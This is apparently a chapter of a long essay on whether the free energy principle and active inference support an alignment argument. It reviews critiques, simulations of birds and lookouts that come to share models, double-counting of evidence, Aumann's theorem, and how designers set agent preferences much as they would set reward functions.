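Other critics doubt that the mathematical claim covers everything. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) showed that different papers had defined Markov blankets in non-equivalent ways. They also gave a counterexample to the central lemma of Friston's 2013 paper as originally stated. Friston and two colleagues replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), and the theory has since defined Markov blankets through explicit restrictions on which variables may influence which.

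Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, then tested the newer version on the simplest systems that could satisfy it, linear equations with noise and weak connections. The criticism came largely from insiders, as three of the four authors later signed the white paper. They found two main problems.

One problem concerns the Markov blanket. An agent's senses and actions don't necessarily screen off its inside from the outside, even if the two interact only through them. The agent changes the world, the world changes what the agent senses, and over time this loop creates correlations between inside and outside that the senses and actions don't account for. In the systems that Aguilera and colleagues studied, the conditions for screening off held only for a very narrow range of settings, in which agent and environment affect each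 other symmetrically. Living things and their environments don't usually interact this way.

The other problem is the step from free energy to behaviour. The theory describes the average direction in which a system moves, given the state of its blanket. A particular system's next move also depends on its history, which that average discards. Aguilera and colleagues compare this with saying that a population's behaviour maximises reproductive success on average, which could be true without helping us much to predict what one animal will do next. In their weak-connection approximation, the average matched the real dynamics only if there was no noise and the agent observed its environment without affecting it, whereas active inference is meant to describe agents that act on their environment.

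Supporters conceded much of the critique. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, called its derivations largely correct and agreed that the usual formulation of the principle is wrong for certain simple systems. He conjectured that a version based on paths through time, rather than momentary states, would restore the principle's reach. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, thought that the critique misread how surprise relates to free energy, but said the discussion around it had made the principle's scope much clearer.

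The most concrete reply came from Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*. They derived exactly when a lack of direct influence produces a blanket. They point out that whether suitable systems are rare depends on which systems one expects to meet. If each part interacts only with its neighbours, most of the terms that could prevent a blanket are zero, and the chance that the rest cancel approaches certainty as the number of variables grows. So large systems with local interactions might have blankets even though small, randomly connected ones usually do not. They left it to future work to check whether realistic models meet the condition.

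This dispute matters for physics and biology, but neither outcome helps with alignment. If nearly every system qualifies, the principle covers hostile machines too. If few do, the principle separates systems by the symmetry and locality of their connections, so two machines with the same hardware and opposite goals could easily fall in the same group.

None of this undermines the design claim. Biehl and colleagues note that their objections do not affect agents assumed from the start to minimise free energy. A program can compute free energy and lower it whether or not cells do.

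### Byrnes and Leventov

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued against the principle to alignment researchers in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, but grants that every mathematical theorem is one too and that theorems can be extremely useful. Noether's theorem, for example, links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, and a physicist who tries to avoid it ends up proving it again. Byrnes's main objection is that the free energy principle is not useful in this way. He had yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that was not easier to discuss without it.

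He illustrates this with a thermostat, which can be said to "predict" a constant temperature and switch on the heater to make the prediction come true. An engineer who thinks in terms of feedback can quickly work out what happens if the spring is sticky, or if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater starts, but someone who thinks in terms of predictions will struggle. Byrnes also objects to using the word "prediction" for what both a thermostat and a weather-forecasting supercomputer do. This is his most important point for alignment, because the ability to build a detailed model of the world and plan with it is a large part of what would make an AI system dangerous, and a thermostat has no such ability.

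Two of his other objections bear on the design claim. He argues that correcting a prediction and choosing an action need different algorithms, because a failed prediction shows what the agent should have predicted, whereas a failed action does not show which action would have worked. In 2024 he added that people can want something without expecting it, and vice versa. This objection applies more to the theory's vocabulary than to its equations, which keep the forecast and the preferences in separate distributions. For example, the gardener who leaves the tap alone prefers wet grass but forecasts that it will probably be dry.

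Leventov answered Byrnes point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). His best argument is that alignment researchers need generality. Nobody knew whether the first general AI would be a reinforcement learner, a language model or a swarm of smaller systems, and a strategy that has to work for all of them needs concepts that apply to all of them. Feedback diagrams suit machines that engineers have designed part by part, but are a less complete guide to neural networks, which engineers train instead.

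Leventov adds that active inference includes a standard form of reinforcement learning as a limiting case, so anyone who models a lizard as a reward-seeker can keep doing so. This is a fair reply to the charge that the theory gets lizards wrong, but if active inference can reproduce a reinforcement learner, it can also reproduce one that has learned the wrong goal. The overlap also makes active inference harder to confirm. Leventov cites DishBrain, an experiment in which Kagan and colleagues connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of *Pong* and reported signs of learning within five minutes. He thinks this result is hard to explain without active inference. But if active inference and reinforcement learning coincide in some conditions, evidence of learning is not enough to choose between them.

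Leventov's largest concession concerns where preferences come from. In the path-based version of the free energy principle, a system's internal states over a stretch of time carry beliefs about its surroundings over that same stretch. Planning needs beliefs about the future, including which outcomes the agent prefers, and Leventov found the published argument linking the two kinds of belief unconvincing. He therefore treats active inference as inspired by the principle, not derived from it. If he is right, the six-step argument has a serious problem well before its last step. The mathematics of persistence does not supply an agent's preferences, except perhaps by ruling out a few that would quickly destroy it, so it cannot show that different agents will come to share preferences.

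### What an alignment argument can still use

Free-energy theorists do not claim that experiments could refute the principle itself. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), a restatement of the theory by Ramstead, Friston and others, puts it in the same category as Noether's theorem. On this account, a principle is mathematical reasoning from which scientists derive equations of motion. They have a theory that data can support or undermine only when they tie the terms of those equations to something measurable. Byrnes and the theorists therefore agree about what kind of thing the principle is but disagree about how useful it has been.

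In a review of the field, Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, names generality as the core criticism of the free energy principle and repeats the usual defence that falsifiability is not a clear goal for a mathematical construct. Active inference, by contrast, proposes a process that brains may or may not carry out, and researchers have begun testing it against rival theories. Kearney's own project is to derive parts of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, from mathematics closely related to the free energy principle. Success would extend the mathematics to another subject, which is attractive in a unifying theory but gives alignment researchers no new way to tell a safe machine from an unsafe one.

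The defence is reasonable, and it means that the premise of the six-step argument has to change. A principle that no observation could contradict cannot be used to predict that machines will come to care about people. A much more modest premise would survive the criticism: *some agents minimise free energy under a particular generative model, because their designers built them to*.

This is useful for an alignment argument because an auditor can directly inspect the preferences of an agent of this kind, at least while the model is small enough to read. For other agents, such as those based on language models, researchers can propose a specific generative model and check its predictions in situations they did not use to fit it, as with the gardener and the valve. If the predictions hold up, the researchers have learned something about what the agent is trying to bring about. But they would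 have learned it from the agent's behaviour, and they could find that the agent is trying to bring about something terrible.

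## Shared beliefs: how agents that predict one another come to agree

According to the six-step argument, agents have lower free energy when they can predict one another, and therefore come to share generative models. Both claims are partly right. How far they hold depends on the part of the model, because interaction leads agents to share some parts and has little effect on others.

### What friends in a dark room can share

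Each of the white paper's six friends in the dark room with the elephant has a model with five parts that matter here:

| Part of the model | In the dark room | Does interaction make it common? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | There are such things as trunks, legs and elephants | Only slowly. The friends need most of these ideas before they can understand one another's reports |
| How states produce observations | What a trunk feels like, and what people say when they find one | Yes for words. For touch, only if the friends have similar hands |
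| How states change | Elephants shift their weight and sometimes charge | Largely, but mainly because everyone is dealing with the same elephant |
| Preferences | One friend wants to stroke the elephant, another wants to leave | Nothing in the story bears on this |
| The agent's own position | "I am standing by the tail" | No, and it would do harm if it did |

The last row matters because a friend who hears someone shout "tail" should not conclude that she is standing by the tail herself. According to the white paper by Friston and colleagues, a shared model lets each friend distinguish what they are all looking at from what depends on her own viewpoint.

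The possible states can also differ more than the elephant story suggests. Among people who follow the same news about a controversy, one may see a safety risk, another a civil-rights issue and a third an economic opportunity. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that these people are estimating different things, so more news will not bring them together. Takahashi therefore defines alignment between models of the world as "processability, not agreement", meaning that each party can use the other's model without adopting it.

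The conclusion "there is an elephant here" is a belief that an agent infers from its model and observations, not part of the model itself. Agents can come to share beliefs within seconds while their models change slowly or not at all. Much of the evidence that people cite for shared models concerns beliefs instead.

Suppose the friends all start with odds of 1 to 9 that the room contains an elephant, and what each touch reveals is three times as probable if there is an elephant as if there isn't. One touch raises the odds to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. By talking, the friends can combine six independent touches, which multiply the starting odds by 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 and bring them to 81 to 1, or about 99%.

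### Clocks, seesaws and songbirds

The white paper describes mutual prediction mathematically as *generalised synchrony*, a term from the study of chaos. Two systems are in generalised synchrony when the state of one is enough to work out the state of the other. In the classic case, Christiaan Huygens noticed in the seventeenth century that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fell into step, because each moved the beam slightly and nudged the other.

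A simple version has two systems with states $x$ and $y$ that follow the same chaotic rule $f$ and pull on each other with strength $k$:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + k(y-x), \qquad \dot{y} = f(y) + k(x-y).$$

If $k$ is zero, any small difference between them grows at some average rate $\lambda$, because that is what chaos means, and before long $x$ tells us nothing about $y$. The coupling shrinks the difference at a rate of $2k$. Together, these effects make a small difference $d$ change roughly as

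$$d(t) \approx d(0)\,e^{(\lambda - 2k)t}.$$

If $2k$ is larger than $\lambda$, the difference shrinks to zero and the systems follow the same trajectory. Each is still chaotic, so an outsider could not forecast either for long, but anyone who knows $x$ also knows $y$. This special case, $y = x$, is called identical synchrony. Systems that differ may settle into another relation, $y = \varphi(x)$.

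The function $\varphi$ can be almost anything, including a reversal. On a seesaw, a simple non-chaotic example, the height of one child gives the height of the other, and one is up whenever the other is down. Friston and colleagues argue that synchrony between agents is special because the synchronized states encode beliefs, so we can read it as mutual understanding. This does distinguish agents from clocks, but $\varphi$ could still link beliefs that differ, such as the expectations of a lynx and those of a hare.

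To predict you, I need a model of you, which must include your model of me, which includes my model of you, and so on without end. *A Duet for one* (Friston and Frith, 2015) avoids this regress in a simulation of generalised synchrony between two songbirds. Both birds share a single model of the song, which each bird uses whether it is singing or listening.

The song comes from two sets of Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. The slower set changes over seconds and controls the faster set, which changes over about a tenth of a second and determines the pitch and loudness of the chirps. The two birds took turns, each singing for two seconds while the other listened. While singing, a bird had to give less weight to what it heard, because otherwise the short delay between a command and the resulting sound disrupted the song.

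The birds started at random points in the song. When they were too far apart to hear each other, their songs diverged, as chaotic systems do. Within earshot, they synchronised almost at once, and each bird took up the song where the other had left off. Each burst of song differed from the one before, so the birds were not just copying each other.

Friston and Frith call this kind of synchronisation "inevitable" when two systems try to predict each other, but they also write that the simulation worked only because both birds had the same generative model. The modellers supplied the song, and the birds found out by listening where in the song they were. The two statements are compatible because the birds came to agree only about this state. The simulation therefore tells us little about whether agents with different models would come to share one.

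The modellers also scheduled the birds' turns, though another mechanism might replace that schedule. According to a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a bird that hears the song it predicts has no error to correct and can stay quiet. When the song stops, the silence creates a prediction error, which the bird corrects by singing. This mechanism still requires the birds to have similar models.

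A bird in the duet has no separate belief about who is singing. Friston and Frith describe the birds' expectations as "without agency", because the song belongs to neither. This works well for a duet, but sharing food would be harder because it matters to each bird which of them eats it.

### Birds that start out different

In a companion paper, *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, Friston and Frith (2015) gave the two simulated birds different values of one parameter, which controls how strongly the slow equations drive the fast ones. A higher value produces a richer song. One bird started at 1 and the other at 0.5, and after each exchange both updated their values based on what they had heard. Over 32 one-second exchanges, the values converged as the simpler singer moved towards the richer one, and the birds then synchronised.

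This is evidence that interaction can make part of a model shared, but the part is small, and everything else about the birds was the same from the start. Friston and Frith compare the parameter to a vocabulary because it governs how a bird turns a storyline that both birds already have into sounds. They report needing several tries to find a parameter the birds could learn efficiently, and they present the simulation as an illustration of what can happen when systems learn from each other.

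Birds that could not hear each other also ended up alike. They heard only silence while they listened, and the best explanation of silence is a song with nothing in it. Both sang simpler and simpler warbles, which disappeared by about the sixteenth exchange. The birds were then perfectly predictable, so low surprise and a shared model do not always mean that anything good has happened.

In *A Duet for one*, Friston and Frith call it almost self-evident that two learners will converge, because if learning minimises surprise, agents do best when they use the same model to predict each other. This shows that a shared model is sufficient for good prediction, but it may not be necessary. A birdwatcher, for example, can learn to predict a nightingale's song without learning to sing like one. The simulated birds converged because each used a single model for hearing and singing, so anything a bird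 learned about the other's song also changed its own. Whether agents grow more alike by predicting each other depends on whether what they learn about the other also changes their own behaviour.

Some free-energy theorists count communication as successful when it brings two creatures' beliefs into synchrony, as in *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference*. By that standard, a mugger's threat can be successful communication, because it works only if the victim comes to share the mugger's belief about what will happen next.

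### Three lookouts and a new language

Birdsong in these simulations has no meaning. In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston and colleagues simulated three agents that have something to communicate. The agents sit back to back and watch for a visitor. The paper suggests they could be birds watching for a predator or sisters hiding from their mother in the garden. Each sees about a third of the horizon and can look a little to either side. The visitor can be at any of nine positions around them, either close or further away, and the agents can tell friend from foe only when it is close. They cannot see motion directly, so they have to infer it from successive positions.

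Each agent broadcasts its beliefs about where the visitor is, how near it is, and whether it is friendly, but not where the agent itself is looking. The broadcasts carry probabilities, so an agent that is unsure has less influence on the others. Friston and colleagues explain that the agents need to broadcast because, if they passed beliefs directly into one another, no boundary would separate them and the three would amount to a single agent.

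The modellers then ran the same scene with and without communication. The visitor circled the group over eight time steps and came into view of the last agent only at the fifth. Without communication, this agent was unsure where the visitor was until then, but with communication it had worked out the position by the third step, because the agent that saw the visitor first had told the others. Communication lowered the agents' free energy at nearly every step. The agent that saw the visitor first had slightly higher free energy at one step, and Friston and colleagues suggest that the others had distracted it.

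In this comparison the modellers gave all three agents the same language. They went on to ask where such a language could come from, in three further experiments:

- **Learning from parents.** A "child" that began with no idea what the words meant saw and heard everything one of the lookouts did. After 32 episodes it had learned the language almost completely. The modellers then replaced the adults one by one with children who had learned in this way, and the language survived nearly unchanged.
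- **Inventing a language.** Three agents started with random, nearly meaningless links between positions and words. By about 128 episodes their links were almost identical. After 512, nearly every position had its own word, though two neighbouring positions shared one. The words differed from those in the earlier runs, so agents from the two groups could not have understood each other.
- **Learning to see.** One agent knew the language but not how to interpret what it saw. When it could hear the others, it matched their performance after about 64 episodes. When it could not, it was still unskilled after 512.

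The last two experiments are the best evidence for the white paper's claim that agents "will come to share a generative model". In both, the agents' models at first differed in how they linked hidden states to what the agents see or hear, and interaction led the agents to share that part of the model.

The modellers fixed the rest. All the agents had the same list of possible positions and the same assumptions about how visitors move. They broadcast what they believed and had no way to lie. They were impressionable because roughly their last 32 experiences dominated what they had learned. They also expected words to have precise meanings, which pushed them towards a language of some kind. Each agent used one set of links both to speak and to understand, which is the same arrangement that made the birds converge. An agent that heard a word in a new sense therefore began to use it that way.

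The simulated agents sought only information. They turned to look at the visitor purely because looking would reduce their uncertainty, and in the language-learning runs the modellers gave them no preference among outcomes. An agent could report that the visitor was a predator without preferring that it be something else. In their discussion, Friston and colleagues say that people share goals as well as ideas, and trace language to a desire to be like those around us. That desire would itself be a preference, and the simulations do not explain how an agent could acquire it.

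The mower can store the gardener's preferences separately from its own, so learning what the gardener likes does not change its own preferences. Preferences therefore need not work like the lookouts' words.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Pooling beliefs is harder than pooling observations. In the dark room, the correct calculation counted the starting odds once and multiplied them by the evidence from each of the six touches. If each friend instead reports a conclusion, such as odds of 1 to 3 that there is an elephant, and the group multiplies the six conclusions together, the result is odds of 1 to 729. The friends become almost certain that there is *no* elephant, even though all six have felt something elephant-like, because they have counted their initial doubt six times.

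In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston and colleagues point out that their agents take on one another's priors as well as one another's evidence, and they liken the consensus to a "hive mind". Sharing priors is reasonable if each agent's prior rests on experience that the others lack. But if the priors all come from the same source, sharing them exaggerates whatever that source suggested.

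Agents that share beliefs can also count the same evidence more than once. Say Ann touches the trunk and moves from 10% to 25%. She tells Ben, who has touched nothing, and he moves to 25% as well. If Ben then reports his opinion and Ann treats it as a second touch, she moves to 50%. Two more rounds take her to 75% and then 90%, although her one touch is still the only evidence.

Friston and colleagues prevent the shortest loop by making sure that agents do not hear themselves. Ann can still get her own evidence back from Ben. He can prevent this by leaving out of his reply whatever he learned from Ann, as standard message-passing algorithms do. But if Ben tells Cleo and Cleo tells Ann, Ann's evidence can return to her even if Cleo leaves out everything she heard from Ann directly. The method is exact only for networks without loops, and groups of people or machines that talk freely have many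 loops.

The white paper requires each message to declare its origin. This would help if the label stayed with the evidence as agents passed it on, so that Ann could recognise what she had learned by touch when it came back to her. Without such a record, unanimous agreement is weak evidence that a group is right, because even a confident group may have made only one observation.

### Agents that talk and do not agree

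Researchers from the same school have also simulated groups that fail to agree. *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022), which shares three of its four authors with the white paper, models a small social network. Each agent holds beliefs about two ideas, only one of which can be true. At each step, an agent posts one of two hashtags, depending on which idea it finds more likely, and reads a post by one neighbour. It uses the post to update its beliefs about the ideas and about what the neighbour thinks.

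The agents have no preferences about what they observe, so they are not seeking company or approval. They choose whom to read mostly by how much they expect to learn. However, the modellers biased each agent to assume that a post is more informative if its author holds the correct view. Since an agent considers its own view the most likely to be correct, it expects to learn most from those who already agree with it, so it keeps returning to them.

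Albarracin and colleagues ran networks of 15 agents for 100 steps, with 100 runs for each setting. They measured polarisation by the gap between the highest and lowest final belief in one of the ideas. In sparse networks, agents often split into opposed camps even when the bias was weak. All of them started undecided, and groups with few links between them settled on one idea or the other by chance. Denser networks were more likely to reach a consensus, but a strong enough bias split the network in most runs even when each pair of agents had an 80% chance of being linked. Splits were also more common when agents formed a habit of returning to neighbours they had read before.

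A smaller test in the same work shows that an agent can understand others without coming to agree with them. One agent read two neighbours who always posted opposite hashtags. When its bias was weak and it expected people to change their minds often, it kept checking both and correctly inferred what each believed, but remained undecided itself. When its bias was strong, it came to agree confidently with one of them, probably whichever it had happened to read first, so its view owed more to chance than to evidence.

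Albarracin and colleagues put the bias in by hand, so their results do not imply that such agents must form echo chambers. But there is some reason to expect it in practice. *The nature of beliefs and believing* argues that changing a deeply held belief is difficult and that belonging to a group is useful, so agents will give more weight to evidence from those who seem to share their model.

The simulation is also a limited guide to how agents come to agree about facts, because its world contains only agents and their posts, so neither idea is actually true. In the real world, someone who denies that an elephant is present can be taken to touch it. Agents that can check their beliefs against a shared world are much more likely to converge than agents that can check them only against one another. Agreement is therefore more likely on facts such as the elephant's presence than on what people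 should want, where it is often unclear what observation would settle the question.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot agree to disagree if three conditions hold. They start with the same prior probabilities, each updates them by Bayes' rule on private information, and their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without limit. Under these conditions, the two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people's private information is quite different.

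The proof is short. Ann's information divides the possible worlds into cells, and she knows only which cell contains the actual world. Ben's information divides them differently. Let $M$ be the smallest set of worlds that contains the actual one and consists both of whole cells of Ann's and of whole cells of Ben's. This is what they know in common. If it is common knowledge that Ann gives event $E$ a probability of $a$, she must give it that probability in every one of her cells $A_j$ inside $M$. Therefore

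$$p(E\mid M)=\sum_j p(A_j\mid M)\,p(E\mid A_j)=a.$$

The same reasoning with Ben's cells gives $p(E\mid M)=b$, so $a=b$.

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later showed how two people could reach this point. If there are finitely many cells and both people keep announcing their current probabilities, they will agree after a finite number of rounds. They avoid double counting because each uses everything said so far to work out what the other must have seen, rather than treating an announcement as a fresh observation.

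Agents that come to agree may still not reach the best answer. Suppose Ann sees the result of one fair coin flip, Ben sees the result of another, and each estimates the probability that the two match. Each says 50%, whatever they have seen, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate. They agree at once, although together they have enough information to be certain.

Aumann's common prior corresponds to a shared generative model. The white paper says interaction will produce such a model, but the theorem assumes one from the start, so it cannot be used to show that interaction will produce it. The agents in the social network could disagree because they did not meet the theorem's conditions. They all started undecided between the two ideas, but they differed slightly in how far they trusted each neighbour's posts, so their priors were not quite the same. Their beliefs were also not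 common knowledge, since each agent saw one hashtag at a time.

The theorem doesn't cover preferences, so the gardener and the mower could meet all its conditions and still fight over the sprinkler. Active inference writes preferences as probabilities, but that doesn't make the theorem apply to them. The gardener's and the mower's different preferences would then be different priors, and the theorem requires a common prior. Assuming one would mean assuming that they had the same preferences from the start.

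### Two chess masters

Two chess masters who have played each other for years share nearly everything the argument requires. They recognise the same possible positions, see the same board, and know the same rules for how one position leads to another. Years of studying the same games have given them similar judgement about who is winning. Each also keeps track of which side is their own.

Chess masters predict each other well, even though each wants the other to lose. If Black has 30 legal moves, a beginner playing White who considers them all equally likely will have a surprise of 3.4 nats at whichever move Black plays. A master who gave the chosen move a probability of 0.9 will have a surprise of only 0.1 nats. The master predicts well by knowing what Black wants, without sharing that goal. A player who assumed that Black wanted White to win would expect Black to give away the queen.

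The masters study each other's habits, but they don't welcome every gain in mutual predictability. A master may keep a new opening move secret for months until an important game. This preparation makes the game less surprising for the player who did it and more surprising for the opponent. Being predictable is a disadvantage against an opponent who will exploit it, so a competitor can have good reason to keep part of their model private.

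A losing chess master usually resigns before checkmate because both players can see how the game will end. By then they often expect the same result, even though one of them has been trying to prevent it.

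## Where values sit in an active inference agent

Near the end of a chess game that Black is losing, both players expect White to win, but Black still wants to win. Active inference represents the expectation and the preference as separate probability distributions over outcomes, and treats both as parts of the agent's generative model. This makes the fifth of the six steps, that preferences are part of the model, true by definition. The argument depends on where the preferences come from and whether the theory limits what they can be.

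In the white paper, Friston and colleagues describe a preference as the agent's estimate of how likely it is that "this would happen to me". Preferences can be precise, such as not being eaten or embarrassed, or loose, such as having coffee rather than tea in the morning. The logarithm of the preference serves as utility, economists' measure of how much someone values an outcome. An agent that expects to have coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4 values them at ln 0.6 = −0.51 and ln 0.4 = −0.92.

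The conversion also works backwards. Utilities of 3 for coffee and 2 for tea become preferences of 0.73 and 0.27 when we raise $e$ to the power of each utility and divide each result by their sum. This works for any finite list of outcomes with finite utilities.

### Two agents with the same beliefs

Suppose two agents agree about everything except what they want. Plan 1 leads to outcome A with probability 0.9 and otherwise to B, and plan 2 does the reverse. Both agents can see which outcome has occurred, so there is no ambiguity and a plan's expected free energy is just its risk, the distance from the forecast to the preferences. The first agent prefers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. For this agent, the risk of plan 1 is

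$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.037 \text{ nats}.$$

The second agent has the opposite preferences, 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. For this agent, the risk of the same plan is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} = 1.146 \text{ nats}.$$

Plan 2 reverses the scores. Under the standard rule, each agent picks its favourite plan about 75% of the time. Neither has miscalculated, and no further evidence about the plans would bring them together. Outcome A could be a hospital receiving its medicine or a thief stealing it, and the arithmetic would be the same. (Identical preferences would not guarantee peace either, if each agent wanted the same thing for itself.)

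Designers need to know that minimising risk can lead to different choices from maximising expected utility. If a third plan led to A for certain, an agent that maximised expected utility would choose it, but the first agent gives it a risk of ln(1/0.8) = 0.223, which is higher than plan 1's. The first agent's preferences describe a mixture of outcomes, and a 90% chance of A is closer to that mixture than certainty is.

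Suppose a designer sets the preferred probability of harm to a bystander at 1%, meaning that harm should be rare. A plan with exactly a 1% chance of harm then has zero risk, while a perfectly safe plan has a risk of 0.010, so risk alone slightly favors the plan that might cause harm. If the designer instead sets the probability to zero, any plan with even the slightest chance of harm has infinite risk, and the agent can no longer tell a careful plan from a reckless one.

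### Who sets the preferences

An artificial agent's values usually come from its designer. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) explain in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that designers need to specify preferences in advance because these agents generally cannot learn what they should do. They regard this as equivalent to designing a reward function in reinforcement learning. They note that in larger applications, engineers often make the agent prefer to observe the reward that comes with the task.

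An experiment by Torresan and colleagues shows how much the details of an agent's preferences matter even when the goal stays the same. Simulated agents had to cross a grid of nine tiles from the top left corner to the bottom right, without knowing at first where each move would take them. "Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on one tile, while "soft" ones spread it over several tiles according to their distance from the goal. Some agents also had "shaped" preferences, which set a different target for each step, marking out a route. The researchers ran ten agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes.

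With hard, shaped preferences, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft, shaped preferences took longer to learn and occasionally failed later. Agents without shaping did worse, and their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 before recovering. But they eventually discovered all six routes to the goal, whereas the shaped agents kept to one. Torresan and colleagues suggest knowing more routes might help the unshaped agents if something blocked a path.

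The unshaped agents also rated some failing plans above successful ones. Suppose a hard preference assigns probability 0.92 to the goal tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. A correct route passes through three of those eight tiles before it reaches the goal. Each adds a penalty of ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats, and the whole route totals about 13.9. If the agent has hardly tried a plan and thinks every tile equally likely at each of the four steps, the penalty is only 1.9 nats a step, or 7.6 in all, because a vague forecast is closer to the preference than a confident forecast of the wrong tile. Another term in the calculation partly offsets this effect, and the agents usually reached the goal anyway because they pooled the scores of many plans before each move. Trying unfamiliar plans does no damage in a grid, but around dangerous machinery, an agent's owners would most like it to avoid the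 plans whose consequences it knows least about.

Evolution supplies some of the preferences of living things. Jan Kulveit, who heads a research group that studies systems made up of people and AIs, gives the example of body temperature in Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. A person's expectation of a normal temperature is a "fixed prior", which experience cannot revise. Someone who is cold therefore can't remove the prediction error by getting used to the cold and has to warm up.

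Learning adds further goals. Kulveit learns to expect to be wearing a sweater when it is 10 degrees outside, and this belief leads him to pick one up on the way out. DNA cannot hold enough information to specify a career, and he thinks people want different things largely because they grow up in different environments and cultures.

Artificial agents can learn preferences too, if the designer treats the preference probabilities as quantities to update. The agent then needs a source to learn them from, such as an expert's behaviour, and the designer still chooses the expert.

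### Reward under another name

The resemblance between preferences and rewards goes deeper than this. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an active inference agent will maximise reward. They start with any reward function $R$ that gives a finite number to each state $s$, and define the preferences as

$$C_\beta(s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta R(s')}},$$

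where $\beta$ sets how sharply the agent prefers higher rewards. At $\beta = 1$, rewards of 3 for coffee and 2 for tea give the preferences of 0.73 and 0.27 above. At $\beta = 10$, the preference for coffee is 0.99995. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ grows without limit, a sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent picks one that keeps its options open. The oddity about certainty disappears in this limit, because the preferences no longer describe a mixture.

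The proof assumes a finite number of states, a finite planning horizon, exact inference, and an agent that already knows the rewards and the effects of its actions. Even then, the standard form of active inference is guaranteed to act optimally only when it plans one step ahead. For example, a corridor might end in two doors, with a sign there showing which one leads to the goal that day, while another route reaches the goal 60% of the time. A standard agent compares fixed sequences of actions, so it has to choose a door in advance. It therefore gives the corridor a 50% chance of success and takes the other route. An agent using "sophisticated" active inference takes into account how it will respond to the sign, so it takes the corridor and always succeeds. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this form is optimal over any finite horizon.

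$R$ only has to be finite, so in this setting, for any reward function an engineer could write down, including one that rewards harm to people, there is an active inference agent that maximises it. This is close to a small, formal version of the orthogonality thesis. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), which introduced the recursive scheme, contrasts the "arbitrary reward functions" of a related kind of reinforcement learning with an objective that follows from first principles. But those principles supply at most the form of the objective, and the numbers that specify the agent's preferences are as arbitrary as the rewards.

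In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020), Millidge, Seth and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing active inference with control as inference, a version of reinforcement learning in which an agent chooses an action by inferring what it would do if it were behaving optimally. Both frameworks start with a model of how actions lead to states and observations. They write that solving this "value-free" inference problem will not by itself lead to adaptive behaviour. A designer has to add something that makes some states more valuable than others. Three of the four authors later signed the white paper, so this point appears to come from researchers sympathetic to active inference.

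Control as inference and active inference encode value in different places. Control as inference adds a variable for whether the agent is acting optimally, and the reward is the log probability that it is. Active inference has no such variable and instead biases the agent's expectations towards valuable observations. As a result, active inference agents explore by seeking information, while control as inference agents explore by varying their actions at random. The two objectives can become identical if the bias is applied to the probabilities that link states to observations in the active inference model. Both methods can therefore express the same goals, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer any particular goal.

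*Decision, Inference, and Information* places active inference among methods that trade an expected loss against the cost of moving away from a prior distribution, including theories of economic choice under limited information. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, consider a mainstream type of AI that plans by reducing the distance between its predicted state and a goal state. They prove that under certain conditions this distance is an exact substitute for the preference term in active inference, in which case choosing the goal state also sets the preference.

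Engineers who combine active inference with reinforcement learning treat desired states and reward as interchangeable. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues write in *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) that the distribution of desired states "plays the role of the reward function". They add that active inference had not yet brought major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning methods. Their hybrid performed substantially better on a range of control tasks, but someone still has to choose the agent's goal.

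### Reading preferences from behaviour

If designers can write any preferences into an agent, it is hard for an observer to work out which ones they wrote. The complete class theorems, which Andrews used to argue that a Bayesian description fits almost anything, show why. These theorems, the first of which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, concern admissible decision rules. Rougier's *HW4, Theory of Inference 2015/6* defines a rule as admissible when no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one.

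A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella faces two possible states, rain and no rain. Each decision rule is a point on a graph, with its average loss in rain on one axis and its average loss in dry weather on the other. The person can reach points on the line between two rules by tossing a coin to choose between them, so the available points form a shape without dents. An admissible rule lies on the lower left edge of this shape. A straight line can touch the edge there without cutting through the shape, and its slope gives a ratio of two probabilities. The rule is the best available when those probabilities are the prior for rain and no rain.

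The theorem needs further conditions when there are infinitely many possible states. According to *Bayes Class and Wald Class*, Wald assumed roughly that the set of states is compact, which rules out states that grow without bound, and that small changes in the state change the loss only slightly.

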